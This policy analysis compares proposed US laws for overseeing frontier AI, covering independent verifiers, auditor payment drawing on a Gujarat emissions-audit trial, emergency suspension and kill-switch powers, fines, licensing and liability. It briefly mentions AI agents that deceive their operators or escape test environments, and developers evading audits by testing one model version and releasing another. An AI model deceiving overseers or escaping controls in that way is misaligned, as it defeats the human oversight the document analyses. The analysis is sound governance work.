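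Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act relies on independent verification organisations, as the FRONTIER Act does, according to Hashim and colleagues. The organisations' findings would matter sooner under MONITOR, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. A mistake could therefore put a dangerous model on the market or keep a safe one off it, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves time for a later report to correct an error. In September, Schiff had called putting truly independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted legislation to require this at every company (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

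The SAFE AI Act would have government employees test models before a company used them internally, which would close the gap left by testing only before release. In the statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, the bill's Republican sponsor, described the aim as bringing in "an outside set of eyes". Discussing OpenAI's proposal for a new private industry of assessors, Khan observed that with roughly five frontier labs, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. She also warned that any requirement to test before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases.

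Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write measurable standards and that an independent audit confirm that each covered model meets them before its release (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). A committee aide told Roll Call that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while third parties might know more about agents that deceive their operators or escape test environments (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Dividing the tests this way is sensible because private testers often lack the classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer about weapons is correct. The plan is still a set of principles, and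 the aide said that how to enforce it was undecided.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let developers pay their evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to report an imminent risk. The FRONTIER Act's deadline runs from when the verifier recognises the danger, which is better because an evaluator may find the worst problem on the second day of a three-month review. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act overall.

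### Outsiders already inside the companies

Some outsiders already work inside the leading AI companies under private agreements. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic compared the six to resident bank examiners. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

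OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. Several specialists may find more in the areas they cover than a single team that can look almost anywhere, but all four could miss a problem that none of their scopes covers.

Both arrangements are voluntary, so the company can decline to renew them. An evaluator that expects to need access next year has some reason to be tactful this year, even if it takes no fee.

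The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. The September accord promised an outside audit of internal controls, which is the closest thing to a compliance audit, and the deadline puts a date on it. The accord lets each company choose its auditor, and a company could meet the deadline by signing a contract before any auditor has looked at a model.

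The arrangements also differ in who controls what the public can read.

| Arrangement | Who can redact | Who can delay or block publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Anthropic has no veto |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can request delays |
| Illinois audit | Developer | The law leaves publication to the developer |
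| FRONTIER Act verifier (July) | Developer, on listed grounds | Developer must publish within 30 days |

METR's right to publish over Anthropic's objection is stronger in one respect than anything in the FRONTIER Act, which has the developer publish the verifier's report and gives the verifier no express right to publish it. However, the bill gives the government the full text, and federal officials or participating state attorneys general can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looks too broad, though researchers and journalists cannot. A statute could combine the better features by letting the verifier publish its own report after 30 days, with redactions approved by the Under Secretary.

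The bill is inconsistent about whether the Under Secretary can see the full compliance audit report. One provision gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted copy, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication. The second provision should prevail, and Congress could make that clear in the bill.

### The auditor experiment in Gujarat

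The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there had to submit yearly emissions audits by auditors they chose and paid themselves, but the state licensed the auditors and limited how many consecutive years each could audit the same plant.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with the state regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly assigned 240 factories to a control group, which kept the old system, and 233 to a treatment group. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories,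 a procedure known as *back-checking*. In the second year, the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit on particulates, or fine airborne dust, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many auditors wrote down a number just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited responded by cutting emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, a moderate improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

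The auditing firms that worked in both groups during the trial reported more honestly in the treatment group, so replacing dishonest firms with honest ones cannot explain the result. Because the factories received most of the changes as a package, the trial can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the back-checks.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

Under the FRONTIER Act, as in the system that failed in Gujarat, licensed professionals check companies that choose them and, in practice, pay them. A ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove the incentive to please the company, because it can pay the full fee and hire someone more agreeable next time.

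Supporters of private verification expect competition to help. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, called for a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". The threat of losing their licences is meant to hold verifiers accountable, but it is weak when disasters are rare. Suppose a client brings a verifier $5 million in profit a year and the verifier's licence is worth $50 million in future profit. If leniency adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a failure that makes the verifier lose its licence, the expected loss is $250,000 a year. Losing the client would cost twenty times as much in the first year.

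Congress could change these incentives without giving up private verifiers. The Under Secretary could assign each company a verifier from the licensed list, collect a fee from the company, and pay the verifier a fixed amount. The bill already requires large developers to pay a fee to cover the cost of registration, so the government would already be collecting fees from them. A three-year term would give a verifier time to learn how a company works, and the company would have no say in choosing the next verifier.

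The bill allows the Under Secretary to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but it does not require any such assessments or say that a different verifier must carry them out. A stronger rule would require a second team to repeat a random tenth of each verifier's tests every year.

In Gujarat, a second engineer could measure the dust from a chimney and show that the first reading was wrong. Back-checks should work nearly as well for direct tests of a model, if the developer keeps the exact version that the verifier tested. They are much less useful for opinions on whether a framework is adequate, because two honest experts may disagree. Independent assignment and payment matter more for those opinions, since nobody can easily prove that one was dishonest.

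Random assignment could also match a company with a verifier that lacks the right skills. With only five companies, the Under Secretary could exclude unsuitable matches and choose at random among the rest. Most importantly, the developer still wouldn't choose its own verifier.

### Resident inspectors and bank examiners

Nuclear and banking regulators station staff at the sites they oversee. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began placing resident inspectors at reactors in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Most plants now have at least two. These inspectors can enter almost any part of the plant without notice, and the NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the plant's employees.

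Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work full time at the largest banks, reviewing loans, trading and controls. The examiner in charge normally changes every five years. Banks pay for this supervision through assessments, and nuclear operators pay fees to the NRC, but neither industry can choose its examiners. Both systems therefore separate paying for examiners from choosing them, as in the Gujarat study.

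METR's staff at Anthropic have day-to-day access similar to that of bank examiners. But examiners also have the legal power to demand documents that a bank would prefer to withhold. METR is freer to publish, since bank examination reports are confidential by law. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be the closest equivalent to either profession.

Inspectors who work on site can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the operator postpone a shutdown for inspection, and the commission's inspector general found that concern about the cost to the company had influenced that decision.

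In the 2012 "London Whale" affair, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on a portfolio of credit derivatives. A Senate investigation reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had about 65 examiners at the bank, but that the bank had told them little about the portfolio and they had not followed up on warning signs in the reports they did receive. An AI company could likewise give evaluators every document they request and never mention an experiment they do not know to ask about. Evaluators would depend less on the company's account if they could search its internal records and training logs themselves.

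### Too few assessors

All these plans rely on a small pool of people. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article in favour of licensed verifiers, acknowledged that the strongest independent work comes from a few small organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate.

A small market also makes revocation harder to use. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after the Enron scandal, left large American companies with four major accounting firms. Three years later, prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought they did so partly for fear of losing another major firm. If only three verifiers could assess a frontier developer, an Under Secretary would hesitate to close one. Smaller sanctions, such as fines or a ban on new clients, would be more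 credible. The FRONTIER Act requires the Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers, which should at least reveal a shortage.

Six evaluators at each of five companies would be only thirty people. The government would struggle to recruit them at ordinary civil service salaries, which stop a little short of $200,000 a year, because AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much. Congress dealt with a similar problem by letting the bank regulators set their own pay scales, and it could do the same for CAISI.

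### Immature tests

The Center for Democracy and Technology cautions that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to. The Washington Examiner article uses this difficulty to argue for private verifiers, which it says could develop the science faster than a government laboratory. Government testers would start with the same poor tools. But the difficulty is a stronger reason to have several groups try different methods than to let developers choose who evaluates them.

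Even a well-designed test can't prove that a safeguard will always work. If evaluators make 300 varied attempts to defeat a safeguard and all fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. Among a million similar attempts by users, that still allows up to about 10,000 successes. An honest evaluator would report the 1% upper limit instead of stating that the safeguard held.

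Outside verifiers should have a role even though current tests are weak, but what they certify should be limited. An outsider can establish today whether a company ran the tests it described, whether it left out bad results, and whether an unauthorised employee could copy the weights. Under the bill, verifiers would judge whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk, which is much harder and which they will probably do less reliably.

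### Security of access

Every outsider with access gives a spy another person to bribe or impersonate. Industry also worries about commercial secrets. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, said the June draft's auditing regime could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk. The concern is stronger when one organisation serves several competitors, because an evaluator who has learned one company's training methods will still know them when evaluating the next.

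Most of this risk is manageable. Evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights, since they can run the model on the company's computers. A verifier can also assign separate staff to rival clients and bar them from taking a job at any of those clients for a year or two. A few dozen evaluators who passed the same background checks as company staff would add little to the risk from the thousands of employees and contractors already there. Companies can also use security rules as an excuse to obstruct verifiers, so the requirement that verifiers report limits on their access is worth keeping.

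### False assurance

A bad audit may be worse than none if it persuades customers and officials to stop worrying. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, approved its quality system. The auditors checked procedures and records. They announced their visits in advance, and the company hid the industrial silicone before they came. French government inspectors discovered the silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. Around 300,000 women worldwide had received the company's implants. The EU later required certifiers to make unannounced visits and to test samples of the product.

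An AI company could deceive a compliance auditor in much the same way, by presenting test records for one version of a model and releasing another. Evaluators could catch this by testing the version customers use, on unannounced dates. The FRONTIER Act leaves such methods to each verifier's plan, but the Under Secretary could require them in every assessment.

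## Requiring permission, ordering a halt and imposing penalties

An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous model can do little unless someone has the power to act on the finding. A government can fine a developer, order it to correct a fault, suspend a model in an emergency, demand access before release, or forbid release without a licence. State laws in the US mostly stop at fines. All three current federal bills would go further by giving the government power to block dangerous models, as Hashim and colleagues note.

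### Where the laws and bills stand

| Power | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Fines | California, New York and Illinois laws; EU AI Act; FRONTIER Act (July) |
| Corrective orders | EU AI Act; court injunctions under the FRONTIER Act (July) |
| Emergency suspension | FRONTIER Act (July); SAFE AI Act draft; AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill |
| Access before release | Voluntary federal reviews; a stalled Senate bill with a 45-day review period |
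| Power to refuse release | SAFE AI Act draft; a draft under negotiation in the Senate |
| Licence | MONITOR Act; arguably the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |

The ranking is rough because access before release restricts a company less than a suspension does but applies to every covered model, while officials would rarely use a power to suspend. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would go beyond a licence by permanently banning artificial superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry.

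### Fines

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for developers that break its transparency and reporting rules, and it counts each day as a separate violation. A company that published its safety framework 90 days late could owe up to $90 million. That is 1.8% of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion, the threshold for the bill's "very large" tier.

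The EU caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table compares the maximum fines for the same 90-day delay, treated as a single first violation.

| Law or bill | Company with $5 billion in revenue | Company with $400 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea AI Basic Act | About $20,000 | About $20,000 |
| California and New York | $1 million | $1 million |
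| FRONTIER Act (July) | $90 million | $90 million |
| EU AI Act | $150 million | $12 billion |

A fixed sum has the least effect on the richest companies, which can also afford the largest models. A daily fine has the advantage of growing until the company complies. For the smaller company, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine would exceed the EU's after 150 days. Congress could combine the two approaches by setting the daily fine as a share of revenue.

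Whether a fine deters a company depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to be caught. Suppose an early release raises the smaller company's revenue by a fifth, or $2.7 million a day. If the company has a 30% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $9 million a day to make the early release unprofitable. A fine of $1 million would not be enough by itself, although bad publicity and lost government contracts would add to the deterrent.

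The total also depends on how a court counts violations. If a framework leaves out five of the nine required subjects, the company may have committed one violation or five, so the daily maximum could be $1 million or $5 million. The bill should specify how to count violations.

The bill's penalty for operating a frontier model without registering is also weak. A large developer owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which it could treat as a minor expense. The bill's general penalty of $1 million a day also covers the registration requirement, but courts usually apply a specific penalty instead of a general one.

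The second weakness is in the section on independent verifiers, which lists the provisions that carry a fine. The list omits the developer's duties to keep assessment records and to show the Under Secretary the unredacted report. It includes the provision that lets state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, which imposes no duty on developers. The drafters probably cited the wrong letters. Under the current text, the Attorney General could seek a court order to enforce the omitted duties but not a fine, and an order cannot restore records that a company has destroyed.

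### Corrective orders

A corrective order requires a company to make specific changes. The European Commission can order the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with the AI Act, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It doesn't need to show an emergency, and it can fine a provider that refuses. This gives the EU more power over models already on the market than any American state has, even though the EU does not license them.

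Under the July FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general must ask a court for an injunction, which can only enforce the bill's own provisions. Because developers write most of their own frameworks, a judge could order a company to follow a weak framework, but could order it to write a stronger one only if the framework fell below the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

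### Emergency suspension

Section 8 of the July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding that gives facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on a new finding.

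For example, a verifier might conclude on 1 March that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. It would have until 4 March to refer the matter to the Secretary. If the Secretary served a provisional order on 5 March, the order would last until 19 April. A final order served on 19 April would last until 18 July. The government would have had about four and a half months to decide whether the danger was real, and the company would have known from the start when each order would end.

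The Secretary can limit an order to particular users, purposes or channels of access, or forbid use of a model without a specified safeguard. If a model proved able to attack the control systems of power stations, the Secretary could suspend its access to outside networks and leave it available for other work. Officials may be more willing to issue a limited order because it is less disruptive than a full halt.

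According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, developers can ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. Ignoring an order carries a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violations are crimes. Defying a final order for its full 90 days could cost $900 million, or 18% of annual revenue for the company earning $5 billion.

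The imminence requirement may be too narrow. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If a model gives a terrorist group usable instructions today but the group needs 18 months to build the weapon, a company could argue that the risk is neither. Suspending the model later would not undo the damage to public safety, since the group could keep the instructions. A better test would be whether delay would make the harm harder to prevent.

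According to the summary, Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on these grounds. The clause protects companies from improvised orders, but it could also leave officials with fewer options than they have now. Hashim similarly argued that Anthropic's draft bill might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is today.

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs says the SAFE AI Act's emergency power targets models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The power would be available almost at once, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. An agency needs time to hire staff and write standards, but it doesn't need 18 months before it can receive advance notice of a release. Congress could require notice and access immediately and add the standards when they are ready.

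A suspension order also works only if the company can stop its model. In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026) describes this as a power for certain emergencies.

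The duty to maintain a working shutdown system would complement the FRONTIER Act, but the two bills let different departments order a shutdown. If Congress passed both, a company could argue that the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause invalidated Homeland Security's order, so Congress should give the power to order shutdowns to one official.

### Federal review before release

The US government already tests some models before release, under voluntary arrangements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart published test results for one model from each company. In 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could let an attacker take over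 a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Federal interest grew in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) writes that the administration had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, but that its attitude changed markedly after the announcement. Roll Call reported that by June an executive order had set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

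The comparison that Hashim and colleagues draw with the MONITOR Act implies that these reviews may be less voluntary in practice than they sound. A company that depends on federal contracts and export permissions has good reason not to release a model over officials' objections. But an informal system does not oblige officials to publish their criteria, meet a deadline or give reasons that a court can review. A statute could add those protections without changing the tests.

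Giving officials access before release is the smallest legal step beyond the present system. Under the stalled Senate bill, reviewers would have access to a model for 45 days before its public release. They could warn the company and other agencies, but access alone would not let them stop the release. Access would be most useful alongside a suspension power, because the reviewers could supply the evidence for a suspension order.

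The Senate negotiations went further. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would impose a duty of care requiring companies to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain unsafe releases, subject to challenge in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

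A legislature can also forbid dangerous releases without requiring permission for safe ones. The first version of New York's RAISE Act barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Each developer would first have judged the risk itself, and the state could have sued if it disagreed. Lawmakers dropped the ban when they amended the act.

### Proposals for a licence

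In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that only licensed companies be allowed to work on models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). The framework published by Blumenthal's office would have required risk management, testing before release, data controls and a programme for reporting incidents. According to CSIS, OpenAI publicly supported licensing for powerful models at the time, before political attention moved to published safety frameworks.

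That proposal licensed the company. The MONITOR Act instead requires approval for each model, and Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. A company licence is quicker to administer because a developer does not need new permission for every release. But officials learn little about a particular model from it, and revoking it would stop the company's safe products along with the dangerous one.

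The senators' later bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, is harder to classify. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above a compute threshold to take part, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes it as forbidding deployment until a model meets safety criteria, which would make it a licensing requirement. MeriTalk describes a duty to join the programme and submit information, with steep penalties for refusing.

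MeriTalk's account seems closer to the bill's design. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system, which could include licensing. Congress would hardly need that recommendation if the bill already created a full licence. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

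### Approval in other industries

| | Medicines | Aircraft | Nuclear reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the case | The maker | The maker, whose own staff make some findings for the regulator | The company that will build and run the plant |
| Main evidence | Animal studies, then staged human trials | Engineering analysis, ground tests and flight tests | Safety analysis, site studies, emergency plans and inspections |
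| Usual time | About eight years of human trials and review | Five to nine years for a new type | Several years of review, plus construction |
| Known failure or cost | Delays to useful drugs | Boeing 737 MAX crashes | Shoreham, a finished plant that never entered commercial service |

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the US tests it first on a few dozen people, then on several hundred, then on up to a few thousand. It must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and provide substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works. The trials take up most of the eight years, and the FDA's own review of an ordinary application takes about a year.

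Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug without the FDA's approval if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day period each time, until doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the FDA's approval before a new drug could be sold.

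The stricter system also delayed good drugs. British doctors had used propranolol, a heart medicine, since the mid-1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for chest pain until 1973 or for high blood pressure until 1976. Some American patients probably died for lack of it. Critics of the FDA often cite this class of drugs, but it includes practolol, which British patients took for several years before doctors linked it to serious eye damage and other injuries. The FDA had never approved it. Regulators could not easily have known in advance that delay would harm patients in the first case and protect them in the second.

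The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate when an aircraft design meets its safety rules. The agency lacks the staff to check every part, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to determine compliance on its behalf. In 2012, Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX as a modification of an older aircraft, and the FAA approved it in 2017.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. The version in Boeing's early safety assessment could move the tail part by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised this to 2.5 degrees and let the software act on a reading from a single sensor. Key FAA engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about the increase. Boeing also persuaded the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. False sensor readings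 triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Delegation was not the only cause, but it made the errors harder to catch. A House committee investigation found that in a 2016 company survey, 39% of responding Boeing employees who did this work reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress limited the FAA's power to delegate decisions about new safety-critical features until FAA staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The agency still delegates routine work because replacing all of Boeing's authorised engineers would take a very large public workforce.

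Reactor builders traditionally needed a construction permit and a separate operating licence. This let regulators inspect the finished plant, but a company could spend billions before learning whether it could switch the plant on. The Shoreham plant on Long Island received its construction permit in 1973. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) required evacuation plans, and the local county refused to take part in one. Shoreham, which had cost about $6 billion, received a full-power licence in 1989, after its owner had already agreed to close it. Since 1989, the NRC has also offered a combined licence for construction and operation.

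Reviewing a reactor design can take years before construction starts. NuScale, which designs small reactors, applied for approval of one design at the end of 2016, spent more than $500 million preparing its case, and received final certification in 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. A deadline can reduce needless delay, but it doesn't make areactor with a weak application safer.

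### What would carry over to AI

In all three industries, the applicant must prove that its product meets the rules. Applying this requirement to AI would have more effect than it first appears, because many tests of AI models are inconclusive. Suppose regulators examine 100 models, of which two are dangerous. The tests identify one dangerous model, clear 70 safe ones, and leave 29 in doubt, including the other dangerous model. If the government must prove danger, it can stop only the model the tests identified, and the other dangerous one is released. Requiring companies to prove safety would stop both, but would also hold back 28 safe models. Better tests would reduce both kinds of error, but until then, what happens to the doubtful models depends largely on who bears the burden of proof.

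Staged trials, like those used for drugs, could also be useful for AI. A developer could first offer a model to a few hundred vetted customers, then to several thousand, and report what happened before releasing it to everyone. But even a drug trial with 3,000 people has a 74% chance of missing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000. A trouble-free trial with vetted customers is also very weak evidence of how the model will respond to people who want to misuse it, because they can wait for the full release.

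Aircraft and drugs stay largely the same after approval, while a developer may update a model every few weeks. Requiring full approval for each update would be impractical, but exempting updates would repeat the mistake made with MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX flight-control software, which became much more powerful after its early safety assessment. The FDA has a better method for medical devices that use AI: it approves in advance a manufacturer's plan for making and testing certain changes. A frontier developer could likewise make the updates specified in an approved plan without further review, but return for review if it added a new tool, gave the model more autonomy or crossed a capability threshold.

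Developers use models internally before releasing them, so approval at release comes late. Patients cannot buy an unapproved drug from a laboratory, and an unlicensed reactor produces no power, but an unreleased AI model can write code and operate computers for its developer. The separate permits for building and running a reactor are therefore a closer precedent. SAFE would apply its tests before internal use and again before release. To avoid another Shoreham, the agency should tell a developer what requirements the finished model will have to meet before the developer begins an expensive training run.

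Whether a halt order works depends most on whether the product has been copied widely. In March 2019 regulators could ground all 387 of the 737 MAX aircraft then in service because airlines knew where they were. A developer can also withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it has published the weights, no order can retrieve every copy. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover fine-tuned versions and bind anyone who knowingly acts together with the developer, but not a stranger who downloaded the weights and works alone. Requiring permission before release is therefore much more valuable for open-weight models than for models that a company can switch off.

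The FDA can count deaths in a trial, and the FAA can compare a wing with decades of engineering data. No agency has an equivalent way to show that an AI model will not contribute to a catastrophe. For now, a licence could require only narrower proof, such as that a model stays below a government-set capability threshold, or that its safeguards withstand a fixed amount of attack by experts.

### For and against a licence

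Supporters of licensing argue that a developer should not be able to impose a catastrophic risk on the public before anyone else has agreed to it, because a fine afterwards is a poor remedy for mass deaths. They also argue that a licence requirement applies to every competitor, so a company can test for another month without fear that a less careful rival will overtake it. This second argument holds only among companies that need the same country's permission.

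Licences may also protect large companies from competition. A $20 million application would cost a company with $5 billion in annual revenue 0.4% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million 40%. OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 therefore does not show that a licence would have cost it much. The concern is weaker while the law covers only frontier models, because training one may already cost well over $100 million, but it would grow if Congress lowered the compute threshold.

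The drug industry offers mixed evidence on whether requiring approval shuts out small companies. Small biotechnology companies still develop many new medicines, but they often sell promising drugs to larger companies that can pay for the final trials. The FDA waives its application fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug. An AI regulator could do the same, and could publish its tests so that new companies don't need former officials to explain them.

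Officials can misuse the power to refuse permission. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA's decision to allow sales of an emergency contraceptive without prescription to buyers of any age. A federal judge later found that the intervention was politically motivated. A president could similarly delay approval for an AI company that had criticised the government. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a court would reduce this risk. Courts might also treat a licence requirement for publishing model weights as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which the First Amendment rarely allows. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that computer source code is protected speech, but it is unsettled whether that protection extends to weights.

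The most immediate obstacle is staffing, the weakness Khan identified in any requirement to test before release. If five companies each submitted six models or major updates a year and each review took 45 days, CAISI would have an average of about 3.7 reviews open at a time and, with ten people on each, would need 37 reviewers. If reviews took ten months, it would have 25 open at once and need 250 reviewers. CSET adds that a licensing body would first have to define what it was licensing.

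A law could require full licences only where a later halt would not work. All frontier developers would notify the agency and give it access to the model 45 days before release. If the agency did not object in that time, the company could release the model on its own servers, and the agency could still suspend it later. Developers would need the agency's explicit approval to publish weights or to release a model above a government-set threshold for dangerous capability. Reversible releases would thus follow the 1938 drug rule and the rest would follow the 1962 rule, so a backlog at the agency would delay only the riskiest models.

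### Liability

Lawsuits can punish a developer even when no regulator acts. In most American cases today, a victim has to prove negligence by showing what a careful developer would have done and that failing to do it caused the harm. Both are difficult to show when the evidence is inside the company. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would help some victims by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would clearly apply if an agent broke into a hospital's computers while doing research for somebody else. It would be harder to apply if a criminal deliberately used a model to attack the hospital, because someone intended the harm.

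Liability has several advantages over fines. The payment depends on the damage and goes to the victim. Liability also applies to dangers that no rule anticipated, and it gives insurers a reason to inspect developers. But it works best for moderate losses. A disaster that killed 100,000 people would cause a loss of about $1.3 trillion at the government's usual value of a life. A company with $50 billion in assets could pay less than 4% of that loss, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to prevent the largest disasters.

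Nuclear law addresses part of this problem through insurance. Each large American reactor must carry $500 million of private cover, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool of roughly $16 billion. The operators therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety. In exchange, the law caps what they owe. A similar AI pool would pay more victims than a bankrupt company could, but a cap set too low would protect developers from the costs that liability is supposed to make them consider.

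Companies may also ask for a *safe harbor*, a rule that protects them from lawsuits if they follow an approved standard. This encourages compliance, but if the standard is weak, it would also protect companies from liability for harms the standard failed to prevent. Khan argues that the other duties in OpenAI's proposal would have little force unless victims of severe harm could sue and companies had no general exemption, and criticises the proposal for stating this only as a principle. Under a narrower rule, a court could treat compliance as evidence of care, but a victim could still prove that the company knew of a danger the standard had missed.

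## Choosing who writes the detailed rules

Fines, licenses and safe harbors all depend on detailed rules about what a developer must do. A legislature can write those rules itself or leave them to an agency, a technical standards body, a specially convened drafting group or the companies. In the United States, Congress must also decide whether states may write stricter rules.

### Five possible authors

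| Author | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Exposure to industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Slow, and slow to amend | Little of its own | Strongest, because voters choose it | Lobbying and donations |
| Agency | One to several years | Depends on pay and funding | Legislature delegates power; courts review its use | Formal comments, and reliance on companies for data |
| Technical standards body | Several years | Deep, but much of it comes from affected companies | Weak, because members mostly volunteer | High, since companies can pay staff to attend |
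| Convened drafting group | Can be under a year | Broad | Moderate, if officials approve the result | Depends on who meets the drafters |
| Companies | Weeks | Deepest on their own models | Weakest | Complete |
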